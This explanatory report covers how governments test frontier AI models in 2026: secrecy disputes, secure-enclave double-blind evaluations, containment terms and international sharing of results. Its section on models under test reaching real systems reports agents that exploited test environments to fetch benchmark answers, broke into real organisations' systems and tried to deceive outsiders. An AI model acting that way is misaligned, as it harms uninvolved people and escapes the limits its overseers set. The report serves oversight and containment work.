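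The White House has defended the secrecy mainly on national security grounds. It argues that parts of the evaluation need to remain secret and that some tests could contain classified information, according to TechRadar's *Federal agencies sued amid allegations Trump admin could be using AI framework*. A spokesperson added that the government would not necessarily "broadcast" unclassified material to everyone either. According to tportal, the government would share the criteria for covered models and its method of measuring cyber capabilities only with developers and researchers who needed them. National security is a plausible reason to withhold test methods, but it does not explain why the public cannot see ordinary rules, such as how a developer joins the scheme.

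Organisations from the political left and right wrote a joint letter asking for the framework's release. They warned that a lack of accountability "would likely lead to a loss of public trust", as quoted in Semafor's *Anthropic skirts UK safety review amid rising AI transparency concerns* (2026). The framework was still unpublished when CBS News covered the issue on 10 September.

Protect Democracy requested the framework under FOIA on 7 August, before it sued. Allen, writing for the group, argues that the executive branch is choosing which companies can release products and which customers can have them, without oversight from Congress. If so, the framework would be an approval system, even though the order rules out reading it as authority for mandatory licensing. Without the framework's text, outsiders cannot check how much freedom developers have in practice.

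In September the two sides reached an agreement in the lawsuit, but the government then declined to produce the key documents, according to The Information. On 30 October, according to Bot Mutiny, officials cited three exemptions for the framework itself, dated 31 July. These covered national security, information protected by the Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015, and privileged government communications.

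Another 28 records identify "trusted partners", the organisations that officials had cleared to use a covered model before its release. The government argues that the names are confidential because they come from developers' customer lists. The earliest record dates from 25 June, so officials were clearing partners about five weeks before they finished the framework.

The national security claim is hard to reconcile with the spokesperson's remark in August. FOIA's national security exemption covers only properly classified records, but the spokesperson was defending the decision to withhold unclassified ones. Some of the framework may have been classified from the start, or officials may have classified it after receiving the request. The 2009 executive order on classification allows classification after a request only document by document, under the direction of a senior official.

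The privilege for internal deliberations normally covers advice that officials give before a decision, so it may not cover the framework, which the government describes as finished. But the government also claimed the privilege for presidential communications, which can cover final documents. Bot Mutiny found no court ruling on any of these claims.

### The reported halt to CAISI's publications

A *Wall Street Journal* article by Amrith Ramkumar, dated 9 June 2026, reported that administration officials, including National Cyber Director Sean Cairncross, had told CAISI to stop publishing assessments of models while the government implemented Executive Order 14409. The article cited unnamed people familiar with the matter. CAISI continued to test models and work with other agencies. Hindustan Times republished the article as *White House Reins In AI-Testing Unit as National-Security Concerns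 Grow*. Later accounts that cite the article are not independent confirmation.

The same sources said White House officials had told CAISI to take down its May announcement of the agreements with Google, Microsoft and xAI while the government finished the order. That would account for the broken link, which the Commerce Department did not explain at the time.

The White House's statement to the newspaper praised cooperation across the administration and Cairncross's work, but neither confirmed nor denied the instruction. Some officials thought Cairncross and his allies wanted more control over evaluations. The main developers are less likely to have asked for the halt. OpenAI had discussed with officials the importance of preserving CAISI and had publicly called for it to receive more resources.

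The evidence that CAISI stopped publishing its assessments is stronger than the evidence about who told it to. In November, the Associated Press's *Staff at the US center for AI safety* reported that the centre had stopped publishing its research, and that Congress had begun asking why in August. The centre has still contributed to guidance on AI incidents and a set of chemistry questions, so the halt seems to apply mainly to assessments of particular models. If the halt was meant to last only while agencies implemented the order, it had continued for three months after the framework was completed.

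In the *CAISI Letter* (Office of Senator Budd, 2026), US senator Ted Budd asked the administration to let CAISI publish its research "to the extent possible". He cited CAISI's public evaluations of models from DeepSeek, a Chinese developer, and argued that these evaluations help American businesses avoid unsafe products. CAISI can test DeepSeek's open models without the company's cooperation, so a duty of confidentiality to American developers does not explain a halt in publication that also covers DeepSeek's models. Officials might, however, worry that the reports would reveal CAISI's methods.

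### What UK AISI publishes

UK AISI has continued to publish detailed assessments. Its reports on Claude Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 name the models, describe the simulated networks and give the number of successful attempts. It also publishes research on how token budgets affect results. After the July incident, it was open about the possible flaw in its own instructions.

The institute has also withheld some information, such as its 2024 biology findings. But it has published unfavourable results about major developers' products, including evidence that GPT-6 Astra would attack simulated software suppliers. CAISI could publish similar results without releasing its test questions or explaining how to carry out an attack.

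An evaluator that continues to publish may still lose access to new models. In September 2026, Semafor reported that Anthropic had declined to submit its latest model to the British institute. Some people in the UK feared that only the US government would review frontier models in future. Semafor gave no reason for Anthropic's decision, so the report is not good evidence that the institute lost access because it published.

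### Does secrecy buy deeper access?

Developers have reason to share more with testers who can keep secrets. In the 2025 work on safeguards, they gave government testers internal documents, non-public tools and helpful-only models, which they would not have given to someone free to publish everything. Private testing can also lead to fixes, such as OpenAI's to ChatGPT Agent, which did not depend on a public report.

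Semafor's opinion article *View: The White House maintains a little obscurity for AI security* defends secrecy on different grounds. Reed, who wrote it, thinks that nobody can yet certify a model as safe, and that the US framework therefore mainly gives the government early knowledge of new capabilities. The government would want to keep knowledge about cyberattacks private anyway. This argument is fair if the tests exist only to prepare the government's defences, but weaker if officials or companies also use them to reassure the public. Reed himself points out that secret tests of medicines or cars would not inspire confidence.

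Homeland Security Newswire's *The White House’s Secret AI Testing Framework Threatens Trust and Innovation* argues that the purpose of an evaluation is to give the public a second opinion on a developer's claims. If the tests are secret, outsiders cannot judge whether the evaluators were competent or their assumptions sound. People may also suspect favouritism when the government clears a model, or political hostility when it restricts one, and the government may be unable to prove that it acted properly even if it did.

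Publication has already exposed problems that would otherwise have stayed hidden. Readers can spot the discrepancy in the o1 results only because both NIST's summary and the full report are public. They can also compare UK AISI's worrying results for GPT-6 Astra with OpenAI's more reassuring ones. Publication is only a partial check, because outsiders can rarely repeat tests run on an unreleased version or with the safeguards switched off.

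The British record is the best available evidence on whether publishing reduces access. UK AISI received helpful-only models in 2025, and in 2026 it tested models with their cyber classifiers off while continuing to publish results. CAISI may have had deeper access in return for greater secrecy, but there is no public evidence of this. Secrecy is easiest to justify for material that developers share and for details that would help an attacker. The case for hiding scores, general methods and the rules of the framework is much weaker, though it would be stronger if developers started refusing tests because of unfavourable reports.

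### Middle courses

Homeland Security Newswire proposes that the government restrict only information that could help someone carry out a cyberattack and publish the rest, including its definition of a covered model and its evaluation criteria. This would address many of the complaints about the framework, but publishing the criteria in full could reveal the threshold officials want to keep secret. Officials could instead describe the kinds of ability they measure and withhold the exact tasks and passing scores.

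A redacted summary could do the same for an individual test. It would give the model and version, the dates, the safeguards in place, the number of attempts and the main results, but omit prompts, exploits and laboratory details. Evaluators could also publish their methods with a few harmless sample questions, and release old questions when they replace them. Secure enclaves (protected hardware that runs only approved code) may let the two sides keep more of their secrets from each other during the test.

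Publishing results without naming the models, as the British institute once did by labelling them with colours, is a weaker compromise. It might be acceptable for a few weeks while developers fix the problems, if the institute then names the models.

Some results will be too sensitive even for a redacted summary. Hickok criticises the executive order for requiring no unclassified summary for Congress and giving no role to the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies on Congress's behalf. Auditors with security clearances could examine the tests, check that officials apply the threshold consistently, and report publicly on whether the process works. The public would still have to trust the auditors, but would no longer depend entirely on the testing officials and the companies whose products those officials tested.

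## How can a model be tested without exposing its weights or the test questions?

In most tests of a closed model, either the evaluator sends its questions to the developer's servers and has to trust the developer not to keep them, or the developer hands over a copy of the weights and has to trust the evaluator to guard it. Confidentiality clauses would matter less if neither side had to show its secrets to the other.

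*Double Blind Evals* (Trask, Messing and colleagues, 2026) cites research that found strong evidence of leaked test questions in the training of about half of 31 models. Developers can promise not to log the questions, but the evaluator has no way to check. *Ensuring mutual privacy is necessary for effective external evaluation* (2025) argues that existing methods protect evaluators' secrets particularly poorly.

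### Five ways to arrange a test

| Arrangement | Who holds what | Deepest access possible | Main leak risk | Main cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Remote interface | The developer holds the weights and receives the questions | Black-box, or grey-box if the developer allows it | The developer keeps the questions | Tokens and account support |
| Testing on the developer's premises | The developer holds the weights, and visiting evaluators bring the questions | White-box | Visitors leave with know-how, or the developer records the questions | Travel, secure rooms and supervision |
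| Interface that runs approved code on the internals | The developer holds the weights and receives the evaluator's code, usually with the questions | White-box, without copying the weights | Results carry out details of the model, and the developer sees the evaluator's methods | Building the interface and reviewing code |
| Secure enclave | Each side sends its material in encrypted form, and neither can read the other's | Whatever the approved code allows, but only questions and answers in the trials so far | Flaws in the hardware, or code that nobody has checked | Legal work, code review and special hardware |
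| Government or classified facility | The government holds the questions and a copy of the weights | White-box | Someone steals the weights from the second site | Computers able to run the model, a secure building and cleared staff |

The remote interface is the cheapest arrangement and suits most black-box tests, but a government cannot send classified questions to an ordinary company server.

When evaluators work on the developer's premises, staff can watch them and stop them from connecting their own equipment. This could work well for a few days of examining a model's internals, but it is less practical for a month of testing because specialists would be away from their own tools and colleagues.

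With an interface that runs approved code, an evaluator might submit a program that records certain activations while the model answers a set of questions. The developer checks the program, runs it and returns the results, and can limit how much data comes back. A model with a trillion weights, stored at one byte each, takes up about 1,000 gigabytes. If the interface returned at most one gigabyte a day, copying the weights would take more than two and a half years. The limit protects the model's design much less, because a few numbers can reveal part of it.

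Testing in a government facility offers the deepest access and keeps classified questions from the company, but it creates another place from which the weights could be stolen. NIST has said that its 2026 agreements support testing in classified environments, but not whether developers deliver weights to those environments. According to *Double Blind Evals*, evaluators who get direct access to frontier weights mostly have close relationships with the developers, such as working as their employees. The paper says there is no known case of an outside evaluator receiving an unprotected copy of the weights to keep a benchmark secret.

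### How a secure enclave works

A secure enclave lets two parties use a computer that neither has to trust completely. The chip's manufacturer builds secret numbers into each chip, which the chip uses to derive a key for signing messages. When the enclave starts, it creates a temporary key and encrypts everything it holds in memory. The company that owns the computer can switch the enclave off but cannot read what is inside.

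The enclave then calculates a hash, a short digital fingerprint, of each piece of software it loads and signs the results, a process called attestation. Changing even one line of the code changes the hash, so each party compares the hashes with those of the software it agreed to and sends its material only if they match.

Attestation shows which program is running, but the parties still have to check that the program is safe. An enclave could correctly attest to a program that sends the test questions to the developer. Both sides therefore need to read the code and disable features such as remote login. If some of the code is a trade secret, its owner can hide those parts. The software can then check that the hidden parts use only operations from an agreed list, none of which can send data out.

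The cloud company and the chip manufacturer could still defeat the protection by working together. The hardware may also have flaws. Trask, Yesilyurt and colleagues note in *Secure Enclaves for AI Evaluation* that earlier secure chips had several kinds of vulnerability, including some that let attackers infer secrets from a chip's behaviour. The paper is mainly about the first trial of such an enclave by a government institute and a leading developer.

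### The trial by OpenMined, UK AISI and Anthropic

OpenMined is a nonprofit that writes open-source software for working with data its owners want to keep private. In 2024 it used its PySyft software to run a trial with UK AISI and Anthropic, in which public material stood in for both sides' secrets. The trial went as follows:

1. Anthropic supplied GPT-2, an old public model from OpenAI, in place of one of its own. UK AISI supplied five rows of CAMEL Biology, a public set of biology questions and answers, in place of a confidential test. Each kept its material on its own servers.
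2. The two sides also provided mock versions, with the same format but invented content. A researcher could use these to write and try out the evaluation code without seeing the real material.
3. The researcher submitted the code, together with rules on what could go in, what could come out and when the code could run.
4. Staff at both organisations reviewed the code and the rules. They could check the enclave's attestation through services run by Microsoft and NVIDIA. Both sides then approved and signed all the code that would run.
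5. The model and the questions travelled through encrypted channels to the enclave, which ran on Microsoft's cloud with an NVIDIA H100 graphics processor (GPU). The result went to the researcher who had started the test. The enclave then shut down, and its contents were gone.

The enclave described in *Enabling External Scrutiny of AI Systems with Privacy-Enhancing Technologies* (Beers and Toner, 2025) proved that it had run only the evaluation code both sides approved. This does not prove that a developer has supplied the model its customers use. A company could submit a safer version for testing and release another. Beers and Toner list protection against such a swap as a possible future feature. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (2025) proposes hardware that could verify that a test is running on the relevant model and that the developer ran certain tests at regular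 intervals during training.

Writing, approving and running the test took 28 minutes and 3 seconds, with everyone on the same call. Moving the material, running the test and returning the result took only 1 minute and 11 seconds of that. Beers and Toner say running the evaluation took "under two hours", which is consistent but much less precise. The 28 minutes exclude earlier work, such as setting up the servers and getting permission to take part.

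Anthropic could not see the biology questions, but it could see UK AISI's evaluation code. In a real test, the code might reveal how the evaluators prompt the model and score its answers. A developer could use this to prepare a model for the style of a test without knowing the questions. Both sides had a log of the actions taken in the project. UK AISI's staff could see the full architecture of GPT-2, which was already public, but a developer would want to hide the architecture of a new model.

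### What would have to grow for a frontier model

The largest version of GPT-2 has about 1.5 billion weights, and leading models now have a trillion or more. An H100 GPU has 80 gigabytes of memory, so a model with a trillion weights at one byte each would need at least 13 H100s to store and more to run. The GPUs would have to exchange data constantly, and an observer might learn something about the model from the timing of those exchanges, even if the data were encrypted. OpenMined lists this as an unsolved problem.

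The tests would also have to be larger. Five questions need very little computing, while one of UK AISI's simulated network attacks can use 100 million tokens. A large enclave would need a way to schedule long jobs, track their progress and divide the bill. Agents also need software tools and a network to attack, which would have to run inside the protected system or connect to it through a channel that both sides had checked.

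The approvals may be harder to scale than the hardware. Evaluators often change their code after seeing how a model failed, and in this system each change needs a new approval. At the trial's pace of about 27 minutes per approval, ten changes would take a manageable four and a half hours of joint calls, but a hundred would take more than a working week. The two sides could save time by approving a general testing program once and letting the evaluators change only the questions.

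### The first tests with real secrets

On 27 August 2026 Google DeepMind announced two tests in which both the company and the outside evaluators had confidential material to protect. *Piloting the world's first double-blind AI evaluations* (Isaac, Messing and Lum, 2026) describes how the evaluators tested a Gemini Flash-Lite model in an enclave without showing Google their questions. The AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute (AVERI) used prompts from the benchmark developer MLCommons that no model had ever processed. Singapore's AI Safety Institute used its own prompts to see whether the model would produce content harmful in Singapore.

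These tests went well beyond the 2024 trial. OpenMined's *PySyft used for first double-blind evaluation of a proprietary, frontier-class AI model* acknowledges that the trial had not protected any real confidential material. But the model in the newer tests, Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, was small enough to run on a single H100, and Google had released it a year earlier.

The evaluators also had to trust Google more than the term "double-blind" suggests. Google owned the model and the cloud computers, and its services signed and verified the attestation. Some of its code for running the model was proprietary, so the evaluators could not inspect all the code or restrict it to an agreed list of operations. AVERI knew this and accepted it. Outsiders also could not fully reproduce the operating system's software, although its source code is public.

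*Double Blind Evals*, which reports these weaknesses, comes mostly from people at Google and OpenMined, both of which have reason to promote the method. Even with these weaknesses, the enclave was an improvement on a promise not to keep logs, because Google would probably have had to interfere deliberately to obtain the questions, whereas an ordinary server can store them by mistake. Encryption adds less than 5% to the computing required. As in 2024, the main bottleneck was the time people spent on legal agreements and code review.

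CAISI began work with OpenMined five months before Google's announcement. NIST's *CAISI signs CRADA with OpenMined to Enable Secure AI Evaluations* (2026), dated 27 March, describes a research agreement to develop ways to test AI while keeping the models, data or benchmarks confidential. CAISI and OpenMined will use PySyft, and the findings will inform voluntary standards and best practices.

The agreement brings CAISI into work that had mainly involved its British counterpart, and could help produce a standard procedure that developers accept in advance. Such a procedure would address the slow approvals more directly than faster hardware would. But the announcement includes no results and names no model or developer. Its examples of what to measure are effects on workers and productivity, so the first uses may have little to do with weapons or hacking. The agreement also does not give CAISI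 access to any models, since OpenMined does not develop frontier models.

### When models under test reached real systems

The measures above protect information from the people involved in a test. In July 2026, evaluators faced a different problem when models under test acted against outsiders who had not agreed to take part.

The Indian Express describes incidents at three organisations. OpenAI disclosed that agents in an internal hacking evaluation had exploited weaknesses in their test environment and retrieved benchmark answers from Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models and data. Anthropic then reviewed more than 141,000 hacking evaluation runs and found three cases in which its models had reached the internet from other companies' test environments and broken into real organisations' systems. Anthropic blamed misconfigured environments and paused those evaluations while it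 added safeguards. In early August, UK AISI disclosed the incident its security staff had discovered on 28 July.

According to AISI's *Incident Report* (2026), the institute ran one hacking exercise 122 times with seven models, with internet access on and the developers' cyber classifiers off. Most runs went as intended, but in a small number the agents took unauthorised actions against real people and organisations, including attempts to deceive them. The attempts failed, and the institute found no evidence of real-world harm. It ended all the runs and isolated the machines within about an hour of an alert.

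The agents used an internet connection that the institute had provided for downloading tools, so they had not broken out of their test environment. In some runs, a mistake in the instructions made the exercise look impossible within the rules, which may have encouraged them to look elsewhere. But agents also misbehaved in some runs where they had the information they needed. The institute had judged open internet access an acceptable risk for earlier models and admitted that it had not revisited that judgement quickly enough.

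*Harvard’s Schneier Praises UK AISI’s Evaluation of Frontier AI’s Cyber Capabilities* (Schneier on Security, 2026) reports that critics thought the models obviously should not have had open internet access, particularly after the Hugging Face incident. The criticism is fair about the timing, since OpenAI had disclosed its incident before the end of July. It is less convincing as an argument against all realistic testing, but the institute could have supplied the tools without leaving the rest of the internet open.

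### The containment terms an agreement now needs

An access agreement written mainly to protect a developer's secrets may not address harm to outsiders. The July incidents suggest several terms it should include.

The safest default is no internet connection, except to named addresses that the test requires. UK AISI now expects its staff to justify internet access in these tests rather than treat it as normal. Evaluators can keep local copies of common tools and simulate the websites an agent might visit, as the institute later did with GPT-6 Astra. CyberScoop reports that OpenAI will review outside testers' requests for internet access and the conditions for stopping a test. Limits should also cover information inside the test environment. In an April 2026 experiment by UK AISI, an agent in a closed environment worked out the institute's name and the likely identity of a staff member, and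 reconstructed a timeline of some of the institute's research.

**Logging.** UK AISI discovered its incident through general security monitoring, after some of the harmful activity had taken place. It has since introduced monitoring that can flag or block an action during a test. Evaluators also need a full record afterwards. UK AISI had to review all 122 runs to find out what had happened. Keeping such a record conflicts with how the OpenMined trial protected secrets, which was to remove everything from the enclave at the end. One solution would be an encrypted record that nobody can open unless both sides agree or an incident occurs. The agreement would have to specify who holds the keys and for how long.

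The agreement should set a deadline, probably in hours, for each side to tell the other about a suspected incident, even if no one yet understands the cause. People outside the agreement who are affected also need to know. UK AISI contacted affected parties and worked with GitHub, the software-sharing platform its agents had used, to remove what the agents left behind. The developer may want to delay publication while it investigates, but a confidentiality clause should never prevent an evaluator from warning a victim.

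**Liability.** Responsibility for harm can be hard to assign when the developer provided a model without its usual safeguards, the evaluator opened the network and a contractor misconfigured the test environment. The law firm Pinsent Masons notes that UK AISI's technical report lists five possible contributing factors for its incident alone. A reasonable starting point would be for whoever controls the network to pay for harm done through it, unless the developer withheld a warning about the model's behaviour. The agreement can divide costs only between the parties that sign it, and it cannot do so reliably if it is a memorandum with no legal force. It also cannot stop a victim from suing either party.

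Either side should be able to stop a test immediately, but a suspension should cover only the work that carries the risk. A flaw in a hacking exercise, for example, should not halt a set of biology questions. UK AISI paused its highest-risk cyber evaluations after the incident. AISI's *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (1 October 2026) reports that the institute could resume most of its evaluation activity. The institute had tightened internet controls, added real-time monitoring and changed how it designs tests, with support from Britain's National Cyber Security Centre.

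The agreement should list the repairs that will end a suspension and specify who checks them. Otherwise a developer could use a small incident to end an unwelcome test, or leave an evaluator waiting until after the model's release. These terms cannot help much if a government intervenes. The White House reportedly asked OpenAI and Anthropic to withhold new models from British testers until the US had reviewed them. The Indian Express' *UK given access to safety-test latest AI models, minister says* reports that, after those reports, Britain's AI minister confirmed in October that the institute was testing the latest models.

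### Does protected testing end the conflict between scrutiny and security?

Isaac and colleagues write that previously either evaluators had to expose their questions or developers had to expose their weights, and that double-blind evaluations "eliminate this compromise". This is nearly true when the set of questions is fixed, the model fits on the protected hardware, and both sides can inspect the code. The Google tests met only the first two conditions, and many government tests would meet none.

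A developer also needs to know how its safeguards failed before it can repair them. In the Google tests, the company could not see the prompts or the model's responses. The most useful government testing in 2025 worked because testers told Anthropic and OpenAI exactly what they had found. For a developer to make similar repairs after a double-blind test, evaluators would have to reveal at least some examples. The enclave still helps, because evaluators can choose which examples to share and keep the rest for testing the next model.

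Deeper tests are harder to keep private. An enclave can prevent an evaluator from copying the weights, but a useful result from white-box testing often reveals something about how the model works, such as which internal features affect its answers about viruses. The developer can restrict who sees the result, but removing all the sensitive information would make the test pointless.

An enclave would probably not have prevented UK AISI's incident either. *Double Blind Evals* speculates that an enclave could halt automatically if a model tampered with its weights or test software, because the hash would no longer match. The institute's agents had a working internet connection, so they did not need to tamper with anything. Closing the connection reduces the danger but may make the test less realistic. Hiding the weights and questions does not resolve this conflict between measuring an attacker's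 full ability and protecting outsiders.

Beers and Toner argue that developers can no longer treat privacy, security and intellectual property as conclusive reasons to refuse outside researchers. That claim was premature in 2025, when the only trial with a leading AI developer had used GPT-2 and five rows of public data. The Google tests make it more persuasive, at least for small models and simple questions. But in OpenMined's deployments up to 2025, the model's owner could still reject any question. Beers and Toner suggest legislation for important research that owners would rather decline.

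## How do countries share the work of testing?

Each government that tests a model adds to the work of its developer, which has to negotiate another agreement, set up more accounts and answer another team's questions. Governments could reduce this burden by testing together or accepting one another's results. They have had an international network for this since 2024, but it has mostly compared testing methods. In September 2026, a request from the US government appears to have kept a new model even from the UK, the US's closest testing partner.

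### The international network

Governments agreed to create the International Network of AI Safety Institutes at the Seoul AI summit in May 2024. It first met in San Francisco that November, with the US institute as chair. The founding members were Australia, Canada, the European Union, France, Japan, Kenya, Singapore, South Korea, the United Kingdom and the United States. They planned to cooperate on research, testing and common guidance, and to help countries with less technical capacity take part.

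In December 2025 the members of the International Network of AI Safety Institutes renamed it the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, and the UK became its coordinator. The new name reflects the narrower purpose of working out how to measure what advanced AI can do. It also drops the word "safety", which the British and American institutes had already removed from their own names. The coordinator organises joint work but cannot require a member to run a test or share a result.

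Britain has influenced how other countries test AI models. Cavanaugh and Camilleri (2026) write in *Britain's AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act* that Britain often helped other countries set up their institutes. Several of those institutes also use Inspect, UK AISI's free software for running evaluations. Institutes that share software can exchange tests as working code, which is quicker and more reliable than rebuilding them from written descriptions.

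### The joint exercises

The network ran three joint testing exercises in its first year.

| Exercise | Who led it | Models | What they tested |
|---|---|---|---|
| November 2024 | US, UK and Singapore | Llama 3.1 405B, an open model from Meta | Academic knowledge, ability in several languages, and whether the model invented facts missing from a text it was given |
| February 2025 | Singapore | Two open models | Safeguards against five kinds of harm, in ten languages |
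| July 2025 | Singapore on data leaks and fraud, UK on hacking | Open and closed models | Agents' performance on tasks from public benchmarks |

The first exercise, a pilot, showed that small differences in method, and in how testers optimise a model, can change the results. A government that wants to rely on another's score therefore needs to know the exact settings used to produce it.

For the second exercise, the institutes translated more than 6,000 prompts covering privacy, violent crime, non-violent crime, intellectual property and jailbreaks. The languages were Cantonese, English, Farsi, French, Japanese, Kiswahili, Korean, Malay, Mandarin and Telugu. The strength of the safeguards varied with the language and the kind of harm, so a model that refuses a request in English may not refuse it in another language.

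The institutes used both human reviewers and a language model to mark the answers, and the model's reliability also varied. They concluded that translators need to adapt prompts to the local culture, that human reviewers need clearer guidelines, and that testers should check the model's marking instructions before relying on its marks.

The third exercise was mainly about how to test agents, so it provides little evidence of how capable or safe the models were. All the founding members except the US took part in the second and third exercises. The US was still working directly with Britain on the 2025 safeguard tests, and NIST said in September 2025 that the two countries' institutes were also working towards best practices for measuring AI.

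The open models in these exercises were already public, and there is no sign that any developer supplied an unreleased model. An institute can download an open model without asking permission and share its results with nine partners without breaking a confidentiality agreement. The exercises therefore did not test the hardest parts of sharing pre-release access, such as whether a developer will agree to it and whether ten governments can keep what they learn secret until launch. They did give members experience running the same test in different places, which they would need for joint work on unreleased models.

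### Ten separate tests or one lead tester

Countries could share the work by having one institute test a model and the others accept its results. The savings depend on which parts of a test take the most time and money. For example, UK AISI's latest cyber range, Zero Energy, simulates a well-protected company network with no deliberately planted route for an attacker. Designing, building and securing it took five months, according to RFJ's *OpenAI pulvérise un test de cybersécurité ultra difficile* (2026), a Swiss news report. Running it is much cheaper. Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026) reports that the median run with OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra took 15.4 hours, used 73.1 million tokens and cost $168.

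The example below uses those figures for computing. The staff hours are assumptions:

- In a full test, an institute's five staff work for four weeks, or 800 hours in total, and make ten runs of an exercise like Zero Energy.
- The developer spends 120 hours on each full test, including the agreement, the accounts and the review of findings.
- A lead tester spends another 200 hours writing a report that other governments can check. Each of the other nine institutes spends 40 hours studying it and takes up 10 hours of the developer's time.
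- In the last column, two of those nine also repeat a fifth of the tests. Each spends 160 extra hours, makes two runs and takes up 60 hours of the developer's time instead of 10.

| | Ten separate tests | One lead tester | Lead tester and two checkers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Developer hours | 10 × 120 = 1,200 | 120 + 9 × 10 = 210 | 120 + 7 × 10 + 2 × 60 = 310 |
| Evaluator hours | 10 × 800 = 8,000 | 800 + 200 + 9 × 40 = 1,360 | 1,360 + 2 × 160 = 1,680 |
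| Runs | 100 | 10 | 14 |
| Tokens | 7.31 billion | 731 million | 1.02 billion |
| Computing cost | $16,800 | $1,680 | $2,352 |

Using one lead tester saves the institutes 6,640 hours, or about four years of one person's work, and saves the developer 990 hours. It saves only about $15,000 on computing, so cheaper tokens would hardly change the comparison. Adding two checkers keeps most of these savings.

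Using a single lead tester would save the developer less time if the developer could reuse its contracts and accounts between tests. If each test after the first took 60 hours of the developer's time instead of 120, ten separate tests would take 660 hours, still three times as many as with a single lead tester.

Separate tests also create a scheduling problem. Ten institutes running four-week tests one after another would take 40 weeks, and no developer is likely to delay a release that long. If they all tested at once, the developer's staff would have to support ten teams in the last month before launch.

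The table leaves out the work of building the tests. If five people each worked 150 hours a month on the Zero Energy range, its five months of development took 3,750 hours. Ten institutes that each built their own range would spend 37,500 hours in total, far more than they would spend testing one model on those ranges. They could avoid most of this work by sharing one range. Each institute could still run the tests itself, so no government would have to accept another's results.

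Countries have good reason to share the work of building tests, which can go out of date quickly. UK AISI expected the Zero Energy range to stay difficult for some time, but GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solved it the first time the institute used it. A small institute could spend months building a range that is too easy by the time it is ready.

### The risks of relying on one tester

If nine governments accept one institute's results, they also accept its mistakes. In Zero Energy, a misconfigured router let the models reach protected parts of the network without first breaking into the outer machines, which gave them an easier start than UK AISI intended. UK AISI disclosed this itself. If it had missed the fault, every government that relied on the test would have overestimated the models. A second institute with its own range would probably not have made the same error.

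Suppose each institute has a 20% chance of missing a dangerous ability. If two institutes test independently, the chance that both miss it is 4% (0.2²). With ten, the chance that all of them miss it is about one in ten million (0.2^10). Real institutes are much less independent. If they all use the same software, questions and helpful-only model, one flaw can make them all miss the ability. A second tester therefore helps mostly by using a different method, and two checkers who only rerun the lead tester's code would add little.

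A lead tester also has its own interests. If it relies on developers' goodwill, it may hesitate to publish a damaging result, and its partners would have no other evidence. A government that leads the testing of its own country's companies may want them to do well abroad. Rotating the lead would help, but few institutes could currently replace the British or American one in testing for hacking or biological weapons risks.

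Sharing results also reveals secrets to more people. If each of ten governments had an independent 1% chance of leaking a confidential report, the chance of at least one leak would be 9.6% (1 − 0.99^10). But separate tests would give all ten governments access to the model itself, perhaps without its safeguards. A developer might well prefer to give one government deep access and the other nine a report, especially if the report omits working exploits and laboratory details.

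Governments already share the work of testing chemicals. Since 1981, members of the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD) have accepted one another's chemical safety data if the laboratories follow agreed methods and good laboratory practice. Each country still decides whether to allow the chemical. AI institutes could likewise accept a partner's measurements and make their own judgement about the risk. They have not announced any such commitment, and it would be harder to keep because a developer may update a model within weeks of a test, while a chemical stays the same, and because the institutes are still working out which methods to trust.

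### What stops governments from sharing results

An access agreement normally covers one government. If it includes a confidentiality promise, the evaluator needs the developer's consent before sending the results abroad. The joint US and UK tests of 2024 avoided this problem because each institute had its own access to the model. Extending that approach to all ten members would mean up to ten agreements with each developer. *Gatekeeping the Frontier*, an analysis by the British defence think tank RUSI, argues that without a common standard, each company has to negotiate its terms alone and is more exposed to pressure from governments. A standard clause allowing named partners to receive results would save time and let all developers insist on the same limits.

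Classified results are harder to share. The US, the UK, Canada and Australia have long exchanged intelligence closely, but the network's other six members are outside that arrangement, so a classified finding might reach only three partners. The US also keeps its threshold for covered models and its testing framework secret, so an ally told only that a model had passed the US process would not know what tests the model had passed.

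Language limits how far one country's test results apply elsewhere. Results from testing whether a model can attack a computer network probably apply about equally well in most countries. But the second joint exercise gives Kenya good reason not to rely on English tests of safeguards for its Kiswahili speakers. It would be sensible for one institute to lead the tests of hacking ability while each country tests safeguards in its own languages.

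The members also have different legal duties. The EU AI Office enforces a law, so it may have to act on evidence of a breach. According to RUSI, AI companies are reluctant to give the office access because it is a regulator. A developer that speaks openly to a research institute may also object if a regulator can see the same records. Developers might become more guarded with all the institutes if the others sent the EU office everything they received, but if they sent nothing, the office would have to repeat their tests.

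Even if the developer and both testing bodies want to share, the developer's home government can object. Britain found this out in September 2026.

### The dispute over Claude Mythos 5.1

Anthropic launched Claude Mythos 5.1 on 1 September 2026 and gave access only to approved US organisations. UK AISI did not receive the model. According to ITPro's *Anthropic reportedly withholds access to Mythos 5.1 from UK safety testing body*, this was the first time Anthropic had left the institute out of its pre-release testing. OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra the same week, after the institute had tested it.

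The Financial Times broke the story about a week later. Minval Politika's *Anthropic отказала Британии в доступе к новой ИИ-модели*, a Russian-language account of that report, describes alarm in the British government and at the institute. A government source feared a trend in which the institute would no longer see the most advanced models. Some officials suspected, without confirmation, that Anthropic had acted at Washington's request. Anthropic declined to comment to the newspaper. At the launch, it had said it was coordinating with the US government to extend access to more partners at home and abroad as quickly as possible.

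On 24 September Politico reported that the White House had asked OpenAI and Anthropic to withhold new models from the British testers until the US had reviewed them. CNA's *White House asks OpenAI, Anthropic to hold models from British testers* identifies Politico's sources as a person familiar with the matter and a senior US administration official. A British official then confirmed the report to Bloomberg, according to Business Standard's *Donald Trump tells OpenAI, Anthropic to withhold models from UK agency*. The evidence for the request is therefore fairly strong, although neither government has published its text or date.

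The senior US official said the White House wanted to review the models and secure American systems before the companies shared the models with partners. Mint's *White House wants US government review of OpenAI, Anthropic's new AI models* quotes the official as saying "this has been our policy with every new frontier model that comes out". The request came from the Office of the National Cyber Director. In June, that office and the White House science office had asked OpenAI to limit the release of GPT-5.6 to government-approved partners, according to Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (2026).

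The security argument is reasonable for a short delay, because a model that can find unknown software flaws endangers anyone who has not yet fixed them, and a government will want to protect its own networks first. The argument is less convincing for Mythos 5.1, because American organisations were already using the model while the British testers waited. A rule that the US tests first would also fit what happened with GPT-6 Astra, if the Americans finished in time for the British to test it before launch. Britain received no access to Mythos 5.1 before its launch.

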